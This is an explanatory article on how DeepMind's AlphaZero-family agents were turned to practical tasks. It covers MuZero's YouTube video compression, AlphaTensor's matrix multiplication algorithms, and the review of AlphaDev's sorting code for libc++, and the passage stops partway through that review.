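# AI agents built for games, put to work: algorithms reviewed before use and systems that act directly

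## Two ways to use an agent built for games

AlphaZero and MuZero are programs that taught themselves to play board games better than any human. DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory in London, presented AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. Both are search agents, which learn to choose actions by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves. DeepMind then adapted them to practical problems such as sorting data and compressing video. Some of the results reached the public as algorithms reviewed before use, and others as systems that act directly.

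On 24 January 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022) proposed new code for sorting lists of three, four or five numbers in libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project. Gelmi told the reviewers that reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, had generated the code. The review stayed open for about ten and a half weeks, until Klauser (2022) committed the patch on 8 April. During that review, on 11 February, DeepMind announced in *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) that MuZero was choosing compression settings in production for a portion of the videos YouTube handles for its users. MuZero picks a setting for every frame, so a ten-minute video at 30 frames per second requires 18,000 of them. No person approves these settings, and none did before MuZero, which replaced a hand-engineered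 program that also ran by itself.

### How AlphaZero learns

From the 1950s on, game programs looked ahead using a method called minimax. As Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play*, minimax looks as far ahead as it can and tries every move, because a harmless-looking move may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, explores promising sequences of moves, skips others, and uses the results to choose the next move. It worked much better than minimax in Go, but programs needed another ten years and the addition of neural networks to beat the world's best players.

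*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines this search with a single neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value estimate between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The part of the network that produces the move probabilities is called the policy network.

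Before each move, AlphaZero runs a series of simulated games that start from the current position. At every step of a simulation it takes the move with the highest score under a rule of this form:

score = Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves from that position. C is a weight of about 1.25. If N is 100, a move with Q = 0.6, P = 0.2 and 60 tries scores about 0.64. A less successful move with Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and only 10 tries scores about 0.84, so the next simulation explores that one. As its count rises, its bonus shrinks, and the search keeps choosing it only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program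 updates the averages along the path that led there. After 800 simulations, the standard number in board games, each move's share of the tries becomes its probability in π, the search's own move probabilities.

The learning comes from comparing π with the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays against itself, records π at every position, and notes the final result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a total error:

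error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the value estimate v is far from the actual result. The second is large when the policy network's probabilities p differ from those of the search. The third discourages extreme values of the network's parameters θ. In effect, the network learns to imitate the search. The search's probabilities are usually better than the network's own because the search examines what follows from each move, so training the network on them makes it a better guide for the next search.

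This guidance makes the search very selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a champion program of the older type, examined 70 million. They also report that AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games the two programs played.

### What MuZero adds

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game for three things: working out the position after a move, finding which moves are legal, and recognising the end of a game (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). Few practical problems come with such an exact simulator.

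MuZero learns a model from experience to use in place of the game's rules. A representation network turns the program's observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A prediction network then gives action probabilities and a value estimate, as in AlphaZero. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions. The hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen, because MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities. With this model, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to work with. The agent can also test plans in the model instead of the real environment, an advantage that *OptionZero* (2025) stresses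 for environments where every trial takes substantial resources.

The learned model is reliable only for behaviour close to what it was trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model's errors grew when it was used to evaluate ways of acting unlike those that had produced its training data. When the researchers ran the search without guidance from the policy network, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of three test environments, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout.

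### Turning a problem into a game

To put such an agent to work, engineers have to define what it observes (the state), what it may do (the moves) and what counts as winning (the score). Mankowitz and Michi (2023) do this for sorting in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*. AlphaDev is the version of AlphaZero that wrote the libc++ code. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) do it for the YouTube task in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*.

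| | Chess | Writing a sorting routine | Compressing a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board | The instructions written so far and the contents of the processor | Statistics on the frames, results for the frames already compressed, and the target size |
| Move | A legal chess move | Adding one low-level processor instruction | A compression setting from 0 to 255 for the next frame |
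| Score | Win, draw or loss | Correct output on test inputs, and speed | Better or worse than the agent's own past results on the same video |

A compressed video should look good and stay under a size limit, which is harder to achieve for some videos than others. Mandhane and colleagues therefore scored the agent against a running average of its past results for each video and size limit. It received +1 for beating that average and −1 for falling short, with the size limit taking priority over picture quality. Training pushes only toward what the score measures. AlphaDev's score measured correctness and speed, not how easily people could read the code, and the team had to work out what the finished routines did and translate them into C++ by hand.

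The two practical games also differ in how long the agent is needed. In the sorting game, the agent's moves form a program, which can then be used without the agent. In video compression, each new video is a new game, so the agent has to play again, and its moves are used directly to compress that video.

### Artifacts and actions

Agents built for games can be deployed in two ways. In an artifact-producing deployment, the agent outputs a fixed object, such as an algorithm, which has an effect only after someone adopts it. In an online-acting deployment, the trained system's choices take effect in a running service without a person approving each one. DeepMind has used both. In *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), it reports adding AlphaDev's sorting routines to libc++ and cutting the data needed for YouTube videos by 4% with MuZero making the choices.

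Newer systems built on language models also produce algorithms for review rather than acting directly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that pairs language models with automated evaluators. Google Cloud made the agent generally available in July 2026. Customers supply a starting algorithm and define how to score the candidates (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush combined teams of agents with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a result is correct (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*).

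Such a proof check is one kind of review gate, a check by people or machines that an output or a system must pass before it takes effect. The libc++ review was another. Faults can still get through, and may then require rollback, which means returning to the earlier version and replacing copies and outputs already in use. Restoring the old file in a code library takes minutes, but it doesn't change programs that already contain the new code. Similarly, switching off a compression agent doesn't change the videos it has already compressed. How much there is to replace depends on downstream use, which is all the programs, machines and people that depend on an output, including those its makers don't know about. A standard library has many such users, and Mankowitz and Michi say that millions of developers and companies use the new sorting code.

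### Searching, acting and learning

Whether a system searches during training, whether it searches during use, and whether it keeps learning during use are three separate questions. MuZero's use on YouTube does not by itself mean that it looks many frames ahead and compares options there, or that it improves with each video.

Search matters most in training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched parts of MuZero's search on and off across eight tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0% and the full system 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training, and chose its actions straight from the policy network, reached a median of 46.7%. With full search during training but none afterwards, the median rose to 90.3%. Searching after training as well accounted for the rest, but most tasks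 gained little from it. The exceptions were Go on a small board and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen something similar on Atari games, where MuZero still played well when it took its moves from the policy network alone, because by the end of training the network had learned much of what the search could find.

Mandhane and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each decision when they trained the published YouTube agent. They ran none during evaluation, because the agent must choose settings quickly. Instead, it took the setting to which the policy network gave the highest probability. They evaluated the final version of the network, which no longer changed, so the agent had learned from search but neither searched nor learned while it compressed the test videos. DeepMind's announcement of the YouTube launch gives no details on whether the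 production version searches or learns while it compresses videos.

The word "online" is also confusing, because in machine learning "online learning" means updating a system as new data come in. A system that acts online doesn't have to learn this way. AlphaZero was fully trained before its matches against Stockfish. It searched before every move but learned nothing from the games. AlphaDev's sorting routine is even further from online learning, because it contains no agent.

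How long a reviewer can rely on a test result depends on whether the agent uses search and whether it keeps learning. A fixed policy network without search gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same input, so the test result still applies when the network is in use. With search, the agent's choice can also depend on how many simulations the operator allows. A system that keeps learning becomes different from the version that passed, so someone has to decide when to test it again.

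### Reviewing an output or reviewing a system

Nobody approves MuZero's settings one by one, but people can still review a system like this as a whole before release, instead of reviewing each output.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was tested as a whole system during training. Silver and colleagues explain that after each round of training, the new player faced the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won by a margin of 55%. Nobody judged the individual moves. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continually, yet it became the stronger player. Dropping the test does little harm in a board game, because a bad version loses some practice games and further training corrects it, but a bad version of a running service affects the people who use it.

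The evaluation by Mandhane and colleagues is the natural basis for a release test of the YouTube agent. They cut public YouTube videos into 3,062 five-second clips and compressed each at nine target sizes, producing 27,558 compressed clips for each version of the agent. The launch announcement includes no pass mark, so it is unclear whether the decision to release the agent was based on these results or on some further test.

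Even a large test of this kind covers only a sample of the videos the agent may be given. AlphaDev's routine for three items could be tested on every combination of three elements during training, and people could then read the finished code line by line. But nobody can list every video that someone might upload. Google DeepMind named this as one of the project's difficulties, since the agent has to handle "completely new videos after deployment". An agent that did well on all 3,062 clips may still be given footage unlike any of them, and its settings for that footage take effect before anyone has looked at the result.

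## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication algorithms that algebra can check

AlphaTensor is a version of AlphaZero that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Neural networks, weather simulations and computer graphics rely on matrix multiplication. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, October 2022) presented the agent. Each algorithm it finds is a fixed list of arithmetic steps that anyone can use without the agent. Algebra can prove that such a list gives the right answer for every pair of matrices. The proof holds only in exact arithmetic, though, and computers mostly work with rounded numbers.

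### Strassen's seven products

The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices A and B is to match each row of A with each column of B, multiply the paired entries and add the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry of the product C is

c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21

where a12 is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A. Each of the four entries of C takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, writes out his method:

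| Seven products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| m2 = (a21 + a22) b11 | c12 = m3 + m5 |
| m3 = a11 (b12 − b22) | c21 = m2 + m4 |
| m4 = a22 (b21 − b11) | c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| m5 = (a11 + a12) b22 | |
| m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | |
| m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | |

To check c11, multiply out the four products it uses:

- m1 = a11b11 + a11b22 + a22b11 + a22b22
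- m4 = a22b21 − a22b11
- −m5 = −a11b22 − a12b22
- m7 = a12b21 + a12b22 − a22b21 − a22b22

Five of the terms appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This leaves a11b11 + a12b21, the schoolbook formula. Because the check uses letters, it holds for any numbers in the matrices.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method uses four, which makes it a poor choice when the entries are single numbers. It becomes worthwhile when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying two large matrices takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix splits into four 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside each of the seven block products, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. If the splitting continues, the work for n×n matrices grows roughly as n to the power 2.807 instead of n cubed.

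### The game

Fawzi and colleagues turn this into a game whose starting position is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products belong in which output. For 2×2 matrices, the tensor has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. The cell for a11, b11 and c11 contains a 1 because a11·b11 is part of c11. Eight cells contain a 1 and the others contain 0.

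A move consists of three short lists of numbers, u, v and w. The first sets how much of each entry of A to add together, the second does the same for B, and the third sets which outputs receive the product of the two sums, so each move stands for one multiplication. The move also defines a tensor, written u ⊗ v ⊗ w and called a rank-one term, in which each cell is the product of one number from each list. The program subtracts this tensor from the current position, and the game is won when every cell is zero. The moves then add up to the original tensor, which guarantees that the algorithm is correct. A set of rank-one terms that add up to a tensor is called a decomposition of that tensor, and the smallest possible number of terms is its rank.

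Strassen's m1 shows why the game is difficult. As an opening move, it changes two cells from 1 to 0 and six from 0 to −1, so the number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12. A schoolbook move always clears one cell and changes no others, but a game of schoolbook moves takes eight turns. A player that cleared as many cells as possible each turn would miss Strassen's solution.

AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so the shortest solution scores best. If a game reaches the move limit, AlphaTensor gets an extra penalty based on how many more terms the leftover tensor might need. The numbers in its lists come from a fixed set, usually the integers from −2 to 2. In most interesting cases, it has more than a trillion possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. The policy network can't assign a probability to every move, so it proposes a small sample, and the tree search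 explores only those.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Checking a finished decomposition means adding up its terms and comparing the result with the original tensor, cell by cell. For 4×4 matrices the tensor has 4,096 cells. With 49 terms, the check involves about 200,000 products of small whole numbers, which a laptop can compute in well under a second. The check involves no rounding and covers every case. Each cell gives one equation, and as Perminov explains, an algorithm is correct if and only if all these equations hold.

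Anyone can check AlphaTensor's published algorithms with algebra, without trusting the agent or its makers and without repeating the search. Sun and Li (2024), in *OpenTensor*, found AlphaTensor itself very hard to reproduce, partly because the source code was lacking. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) adds that the original paper gives no estimate of how long the trained agent must run to find its algorithms.

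Finding a short decomposition is much harder. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But it is easy to build a tensor from a known solution, and DeepMind used this to make 5 million training examples by adding up randomly chosen moves. Fawzi and colleagues found that without these examples, the agent needed 64 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, as many as the schoolbook method, while the full system needed 49.

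The check can't rule out a shorter algorithm. For 3×3 matrices, Julian Laderman found a method with 23 multiplications in 1976, and AlphaTensor found nothing shorter. In October 2026, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* proved that 23 are necessary in arithmetic modulo 2. Perminov notes that this also settles the question for algorithms with whole-number coefficients. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be 21 or 22.

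### The 2022 results and the records since

AlphaTensor's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. It works only modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In this arithmetic, adding and subtracting are the same, so an unwanted product that appears twice in a sum cancels out, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it would leave an error of twice its value.

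The team tried to convert their 47-multiplication algorithms to ordinary arithmetic by changing some of the 1s to −1s. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, proved that no choice of signs works. Other 47-multiplication algorithms for ordinary arithmetic might still exist.

Some of the other results apply to ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix using 76 multiplications, while the best earlier method used 80. By combining its small algorithms, the team improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes. For skew-symmetric matrices, a special type, people spotted a pattern in the agent's small solutions and proved that it works at every size. The resulting algorithm multiplies such a matrix by a list of n numbers using about n²/2 multiplications, half as many as before.

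In ordinary arithmetic, the record for 4×4 matrices stayed at 49 multiplications until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found an algorithm with 48 in 2025. An older method by Shmuel Winograd also uses 48, but it requires a·b to equal b·a, which fails when a and b are blocks, so the method can't be repeated on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's algorithm uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, and multiplying two of them takes several ordinary multiplications. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* gave an equivalent version that needs only fractions. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) point out in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024, but his algorithm can't be rewritten without complex numbers.

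Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, give the 4×4 counts as of October 2026:

| Matrices | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 48 |

Many of the newer records for larger sizes come from flip graph search, which needs no neural network. It starts from a correct algorithm and makes random changes that keep it correct, such as shifting part of one term into another. Sometimes two terms merge, which saves a multiplication. In June 2026, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* used this approach to lower the multiplication count for a 4×8 matrix times an 8×8 matrix from 182 to 180, and it also lowered the counts for many other sizes.

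The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that describes how the work of multiplying n × n matrices grows as they get larger. Strassen's method gives 2.807, and the 48-multiplication algorithm gives 2.792. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains OpenAI's proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint of 24 November in which OpenAI claims that the exponent is exactly 9/4, with a proof that a computer has checked only in part. But a method with a low exponent may save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses, so algorithms for small matrices still matter for practical computing.

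### Speed on actual chips

Using fewer multiplications doesn't guarantee a faster program, so in a separate experiment Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded AlphaTensor for speed. Each time the agent found a correct algorithm, a server timed it on the target chip. The targets were Nvidia's V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2, a chip for machine learning. The task was to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, each split into a 4×4 grid of blocks.

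The speed-ups below are relative to the standard multiplication routine on the same chip.

| | V100, size 8,192 | V100, size 20,480 | TPU v2, size 8,192 | TPU v2, size 20,480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 4.3% | 21.3% | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| AlphaTensor | 8.5% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 13.9% |

DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), rounds this to "10-20% faster". A large part of the gain comes from Strassen's 1969 idea, and AlphaTensor adds about 3 to 6 percentage points in these four cases. AlphaTensor's fast algorithms use 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions. They run faster because the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, can combine their steps more efficiently.

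Such gains depend heavily on the chip. When the team ran each algorithm on the other chip, the speed-ups fell to between 2.8% and 4.4%. Speed was hard to measure even on a single type of chip. In early tests, one algorithm's estimated speed-up over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the graphics processor kept changing its clock frequency. The team then timed both methods one after the other and fixed the frequency for the final results.

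The timings also leave out the time needed to move the matrices into the chip's memory, split them into blocks and reassemble the result. Fawzi and colleagues argue that users often perform many multiplications in a row, which spreads out the time spent moving data, and that specially written code could make the splitting and reassembly take almost no extra time. A user without such code would gain less.

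### Rounding, memory and additions

Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits, so an algorithm that is exact on paper can lose accuracy. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and that a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1.234 and b22 = 1,000. The schoolbook method gives c12 = 1 × 1.234 + 0 × 1,000 = 1.234. Strassen's method first computes m3 = 1.234 − 1,000 = −998.766, which the computer rounds to −998.8. It then adds m5 = 1,000, which cancels the large number but gives 1.2, because rounding m3 lost the last two digits of the answer.

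Algorithms that pass the algebraic check can still differ in how much rounding error they produce. *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) found that the error increases each time a method of this kind is applied inside itself. Fawzi and colleagues compared their 4×4 algorithms for ordinary arithmetic using that paper's stability factor, E, where a lower value means a tighter limit on the error. Strassen's method applied twice has an E of 144, while AlphaTensor's algorithms range from 136 to 1,046, about seven times Strassen's value. The best is slightly more stable than Strassen's, although the agent received no reward for stability.

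AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 essentially different 4×4 algorithms with 49 multiplications. *Numerical stability and tensor nuclear norm* (2022) proposes stability as the natural way to choose among them. Dumas and colleagues later rewrote the 48-multiplication algorithm to reduce rounding error, and in tests on random matrices the new version was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods they compared. Strassen's method still has the best error bound on the traditional worst-case measure.

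The algebra also leaves out memory use. In the 4×4 scheme, each of the 49 block products is one sixteenth the size of the final matrix, so storing them all at once would take about three times as much memory as the result. Careful programmers can reuse the space, but the decomposition doesn't specify how.

Additions also affect an algorithm's speed. The first version of the 48-multiplication algorithm without complex numbers needed 315 additions and other simple operations, and Dumas and colleagues reduced this to 204. Even so, their figures imply that it needs fewer total operations than Winograd's version of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about a million rows. Variants that first convert the matrices into another form narrow the gap. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) also objects that algorithms found by AI often contain fractions, large whole numbers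 or complex numbers, which slow down the hardware.

### Whether anyone uses the algorithms

According to DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* page, programs based on AlphaZero have produced faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, sorting and hashing, which computers now run "trillions of times a day". DeepMind doesn't name any library, product or customer on that page that uses the matrix multiplication algorithms. In its 2022 announcement, it didn't report any deployment either and said only that the algorithms "could" make computations more efficient.

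No known record shows a standard library adopting an AlphaTensor algorithm. AlphaDev's sorting code, by contrast, has a public review with names and dates. DeepMind's figure combines matrix multiplication, sorting and hashing, so sorting and hashing could account for nearly all of it. Google may also use the matrix algorithms in its own software without announcing it, and others can copy them from DeepMind's public code repository.

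The claim of large-scale use therefore remains unconfirmed for matrix multiplication. Even if it is true, people outside the company can't tell which of the thousands of algorithms is running, on which chips, or how much rounding error its users accept.

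## AlphaDev: how machine-found sorting code passed review into libc++

The AlphaDev routines that libc++ accepted sort lists of exactly three, four or five numbers. Short lists matter because a sorting function splits a long list into shorter and shorter pieces, then uses small routines like these to help sort the shortest ones. Sorting one long list can call them thousands of times.

### A game of adding instructions

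A compiler turns a program written in a language such as C++ into assembly instructions, the elementary steps that a processor carries out. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, had AlphaDev write assembly directly, adding one instruction per move to an initially empty program. Three kinds of instruction do most of the work:

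- mov copies a number from one place to another.
- cmp compares two numbers and records the outcome.
- cmov, the conditional move, copies a number only if the last comparison had a particular outcome.

Conditional moves let a program sort without branches, which are points where the next instruction depends on an earlier result. Processors predict that result instead of waiting for it, and a wrong prediction wastes the work that followed. When the numbers are in random order, many predictions are wrong.

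Programmers already wrote good branchless code with sorting networks, which are fixed series of steps that each put two numbers in order. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) write one such step in four instructions (a mov, a cmp and two cmovs). Sorting three numbers takes three steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more, for a total of 18, compared with 17 for AlphaDev.

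| Items | Instructions, human benchmark | Instructions, AlphaDev | Lists needed to test every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 75 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 541 |

To reward correctness, the system ran the unfinished program on the test lists after each move and compared the results with the sorted lists. The team penalised every added instruction as a substitute for measuring speed, having found a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and running time among correct branchless programs for three to five items.

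Program length was a poor substitute for running time in a second group of routines, which accept lists of varying length and therefore need branches. The correlation between length and running time was −0.02 for routines that sort up to four items and −0.68 for those that sort up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. For this group, the team rewarded measured speed instead. They timed programs on several machines and used the fifth percentile of the measurements, because interference from other software almost always makes a program look slower. AlphaDev also learned to predict running times, so the team had to measure fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Only the fixed-length routines went into libc++.

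### Testing every possible order

For a program that sorts three items, 13 test lists are enough. Six contain three different numbers, one list for each order, six contain a pair of equal numbers, and one contains three equal numbers. These cover every case because the instructions only copy and compare numbers, so a program goes through the same steps for 900, 5, 70 as for 3, 1, 2.

The number of lists to test grows quickly, reaching 545,835 for eight items. Under the zero-one principle, a well-known shortcut for testing sorting networks, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list, so eight items need only 256 tests. Mankowitz and colleagues found that the shortcut does not always work for assembly programs. Their counterexample is a 26-instruction program that sorts every list of four zeros and ones but can't sort 4, 3, 2, 1. Each step in a network compares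 two numbers and can swap only those two, while an assembly program can compare one pair and then move something else. The team could test every case for three to five items, but to use the shortcut for six to eight, they had to restrict AlphaDev to programs for which it is valid.

Such complete tests are possible only because short lists have so few cases. Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev to decode numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. Its routine was about three times as fast as the human benchmark for single values. However, the correctness reward was based on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, so it could have missed an error on an unusual input.

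Google DeepMind's public code repository for the project, *AlphaDev* (2023), contains the finished sorting routines and a test program that anyone can run. It includes the agent only as pseudocode, which a computer can't execute. The tests also apply to the assembly programs, which differ from the code that libc++ received.

### Rewriting the result in C++

The team translated AlphaDev's routines into C++ because assembly for Intel and AMD processors doesn't run on ARM chips, and a library function has to sort many types of number. For sorting five items, they started from a 43-instruction routine instead of the 42-instruction one because the longer routine led to more efficient C++.

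LLVM's source code from soon after the merge shows how the three-item routine works. Call the three positions x, y and z, and let t be a temporary copy. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the routine proceeds as follows:

| Step | x | y | z | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Compare y with z. 1 is smaller than 2, so both stay. | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Compare z with x. 2 is smaller than 3, so t gets 2 and z gets 3. | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
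| Compare t with y. 2 is not smaller than 1, so x gets 1 and y gets 2. | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

AlphaDev's discovery is in the last step. If t, which holds the smaller of x and z, had been smaller than y, the routine would have left x unchanged instead of copying t into it. This works because the first step has already ensured that z is not smaller than y. If t is smaller than y, it must therefore equal x, so x already has the right value. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move. An ordinary compare-and-swap step would have to save one of its two numbers before overwriting it, but the swap move works without saving either number.

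The trick works only if y and z are already in order. Without the first step, the list 3, 2, 1 would come out as 3, 2, 3, losing the 1 and repeating the 3.

The other two routines are less novel. The four-item version is five ordinary compare-and-swap steps, which Ullrich and Hack identify as the standard form of the best sorting network for four items. The five-item version uses the swap move three times, which reduces it from 46 instructions to 43. A later version of LLVM still contains the three-item logic in revised form.

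Translating the routines into C++ also gave up control over the instructions. The C++ code uses expressions that choose between two values based on a comparison. A compiler can turn such an expression into a conditional move, but it can also produce a branch, which brings back the slowdown the routine was meant to avoid. The result is correct either way, so detecting a branch requires reading the compiled code or timing it, not just testing for correctness.

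### What "70% faster" means

In DeepMind's announcement, Mankowitz and Michi write that the library's sorting is up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. A few days later, Google DeepMind repeated the 70% figure without "up to" or naming a processor. Mankowitz and colleagues give the full results in the supplement to their paper. The table below shows how sorting time changed when the new code replaced the old, so a negative number is an improvement.

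| | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items, 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% |
| 5 items, 64-bit integers | −71.0% | −59.1% | −73.7% |
| 5 items, decimal numbers (floats) | −71.1% | −59.2% | −78.6% |
| 262,144 items, 32-bit integers | −1.0% | −1.7% | no significant change |
| 262,144 items, 64-bit integers | −1.3% | −0.5% | −2.8% |
| 262,144 items, decimal numbers (floats) | +1.2% | −1.6% | −0.8% |

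The 70% figure is fair for five-item lists, a cut in time that makes sorting more than three times as fast. But the 1.7% figure for long lists matches 32-bit integers on one ARM processor. In other tests, the effect on long lists ranged from a 2.8% gain to a 1.2% loss. At 16 items, the gain was already down to about 11% at best.

The source code helps explain why the gain shrinks. When a piece of a long list has between 6 and 30 numbers, libc++ uses the new code only to order the first three, then inserts the rest one at a time. The merged version also still used the old routines to choose the value at which to split a list, because only those return the number of swaps they made.

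The speedups are also measured against the old libc++ code, which used branches, rather than the sorting networks that served as the human benchmark for instruction counts. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the improvement to both the branchless code and the swap move. But the four-item routine, which has no swap move, cut sorting time by 57% to 75%, so most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing branches, which people already knew how to do.

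### The review

Gelmi, a member of the AlphaDev team, submitted the machine-generated code on 24 January 2022. Klauser, a libc++ developer, replied 22 minutes later with four corrections. One was to give a more meaningful name to a helper function the team had called "magic swap", which Klauser said was "a really bad name". Over the next few days the reviewers discussed style, and by early February Klauser had read the sorting logic and approved it.

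Klauser had also noticed poor benchmark results for some four-item lists. Gelmi explained that those benchmarks sort the same arrangement repeatedly, so the processor soon predicts every branch correctly and the old code runs at its fastest. Gelmi argued that this repetition is unrealistic, and the new code did well on random lists. Another reviewer thought that faster sorting of long lists would justify slower sorting of tiny ones.

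The new code at first covered only whole numbers, and Gelmi extended it to decimal numbers on 1 February. Klauser then suggested including other small types, such as an optional integer, which contains either a number or nothing. When Gelmi tried this, the speed hardly changed on Skylake, but on ARM sorting became 14.5% slower for four items, 13.5% slower for five and 5.7% slower for sixteen. Gelmi thought the compiler wasn't producing conditional moves for this type and wondered whether the library could detect when it would. Klauser answered, "I don't see a way to force clang to generate the cmovs" (clang is LLVM's C++ compiler), and the patch left optional integers out.

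A third reviewer, who used the name Quuxplusone, found a fault in how the code handled comparators. A comparator is the function, often supplied by the user, that tells a sorting routine which of two items comes first. It can carry its own data, so copying it takes time, and libc++ had a test to check that sorting didn't copy comparators. The new code did copy them, and the reviewer asked why the test had missed it. The test sorted pointers, which are memory addresses, while the new code handled only numbers, so the test never ran it. Gelmi fixed the copying and extended the test to integers and to lists of three, four and five items.

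In February the same reviewer suggested putting the patch on hold. The developers were going to write a second sorting function, `ranges::sort`, and finishing that before changing the algorithm seemed sensible. Klauser expected to start on the new function in four to six months at the earliest, and the review went on.

The most important change concerned slow comparators. Suppose a program sorts a list of row numbers by looking up each row in a table and comparing the contents. The items are plain integers, so the new code would apply, but every comparison takes much longer than a wrongly guessed branch. The new routines save branches by always making the same number of comparisons, and this is usually more than the old ones needed:

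| Items | Comparisons, old routine | Comparisons, new routine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 10 | 9 |

The old routine needs about 7.7 comparisons on average to sort a random list of five different numbers. Gelmi wrote on 4 March that the team was "pretty certain" the new code would be slower with complicated comparators. The team had dealt with this by excluding pointers, because programmers often sort them with their own comparators, but the exclusion did not cover the row numbers.

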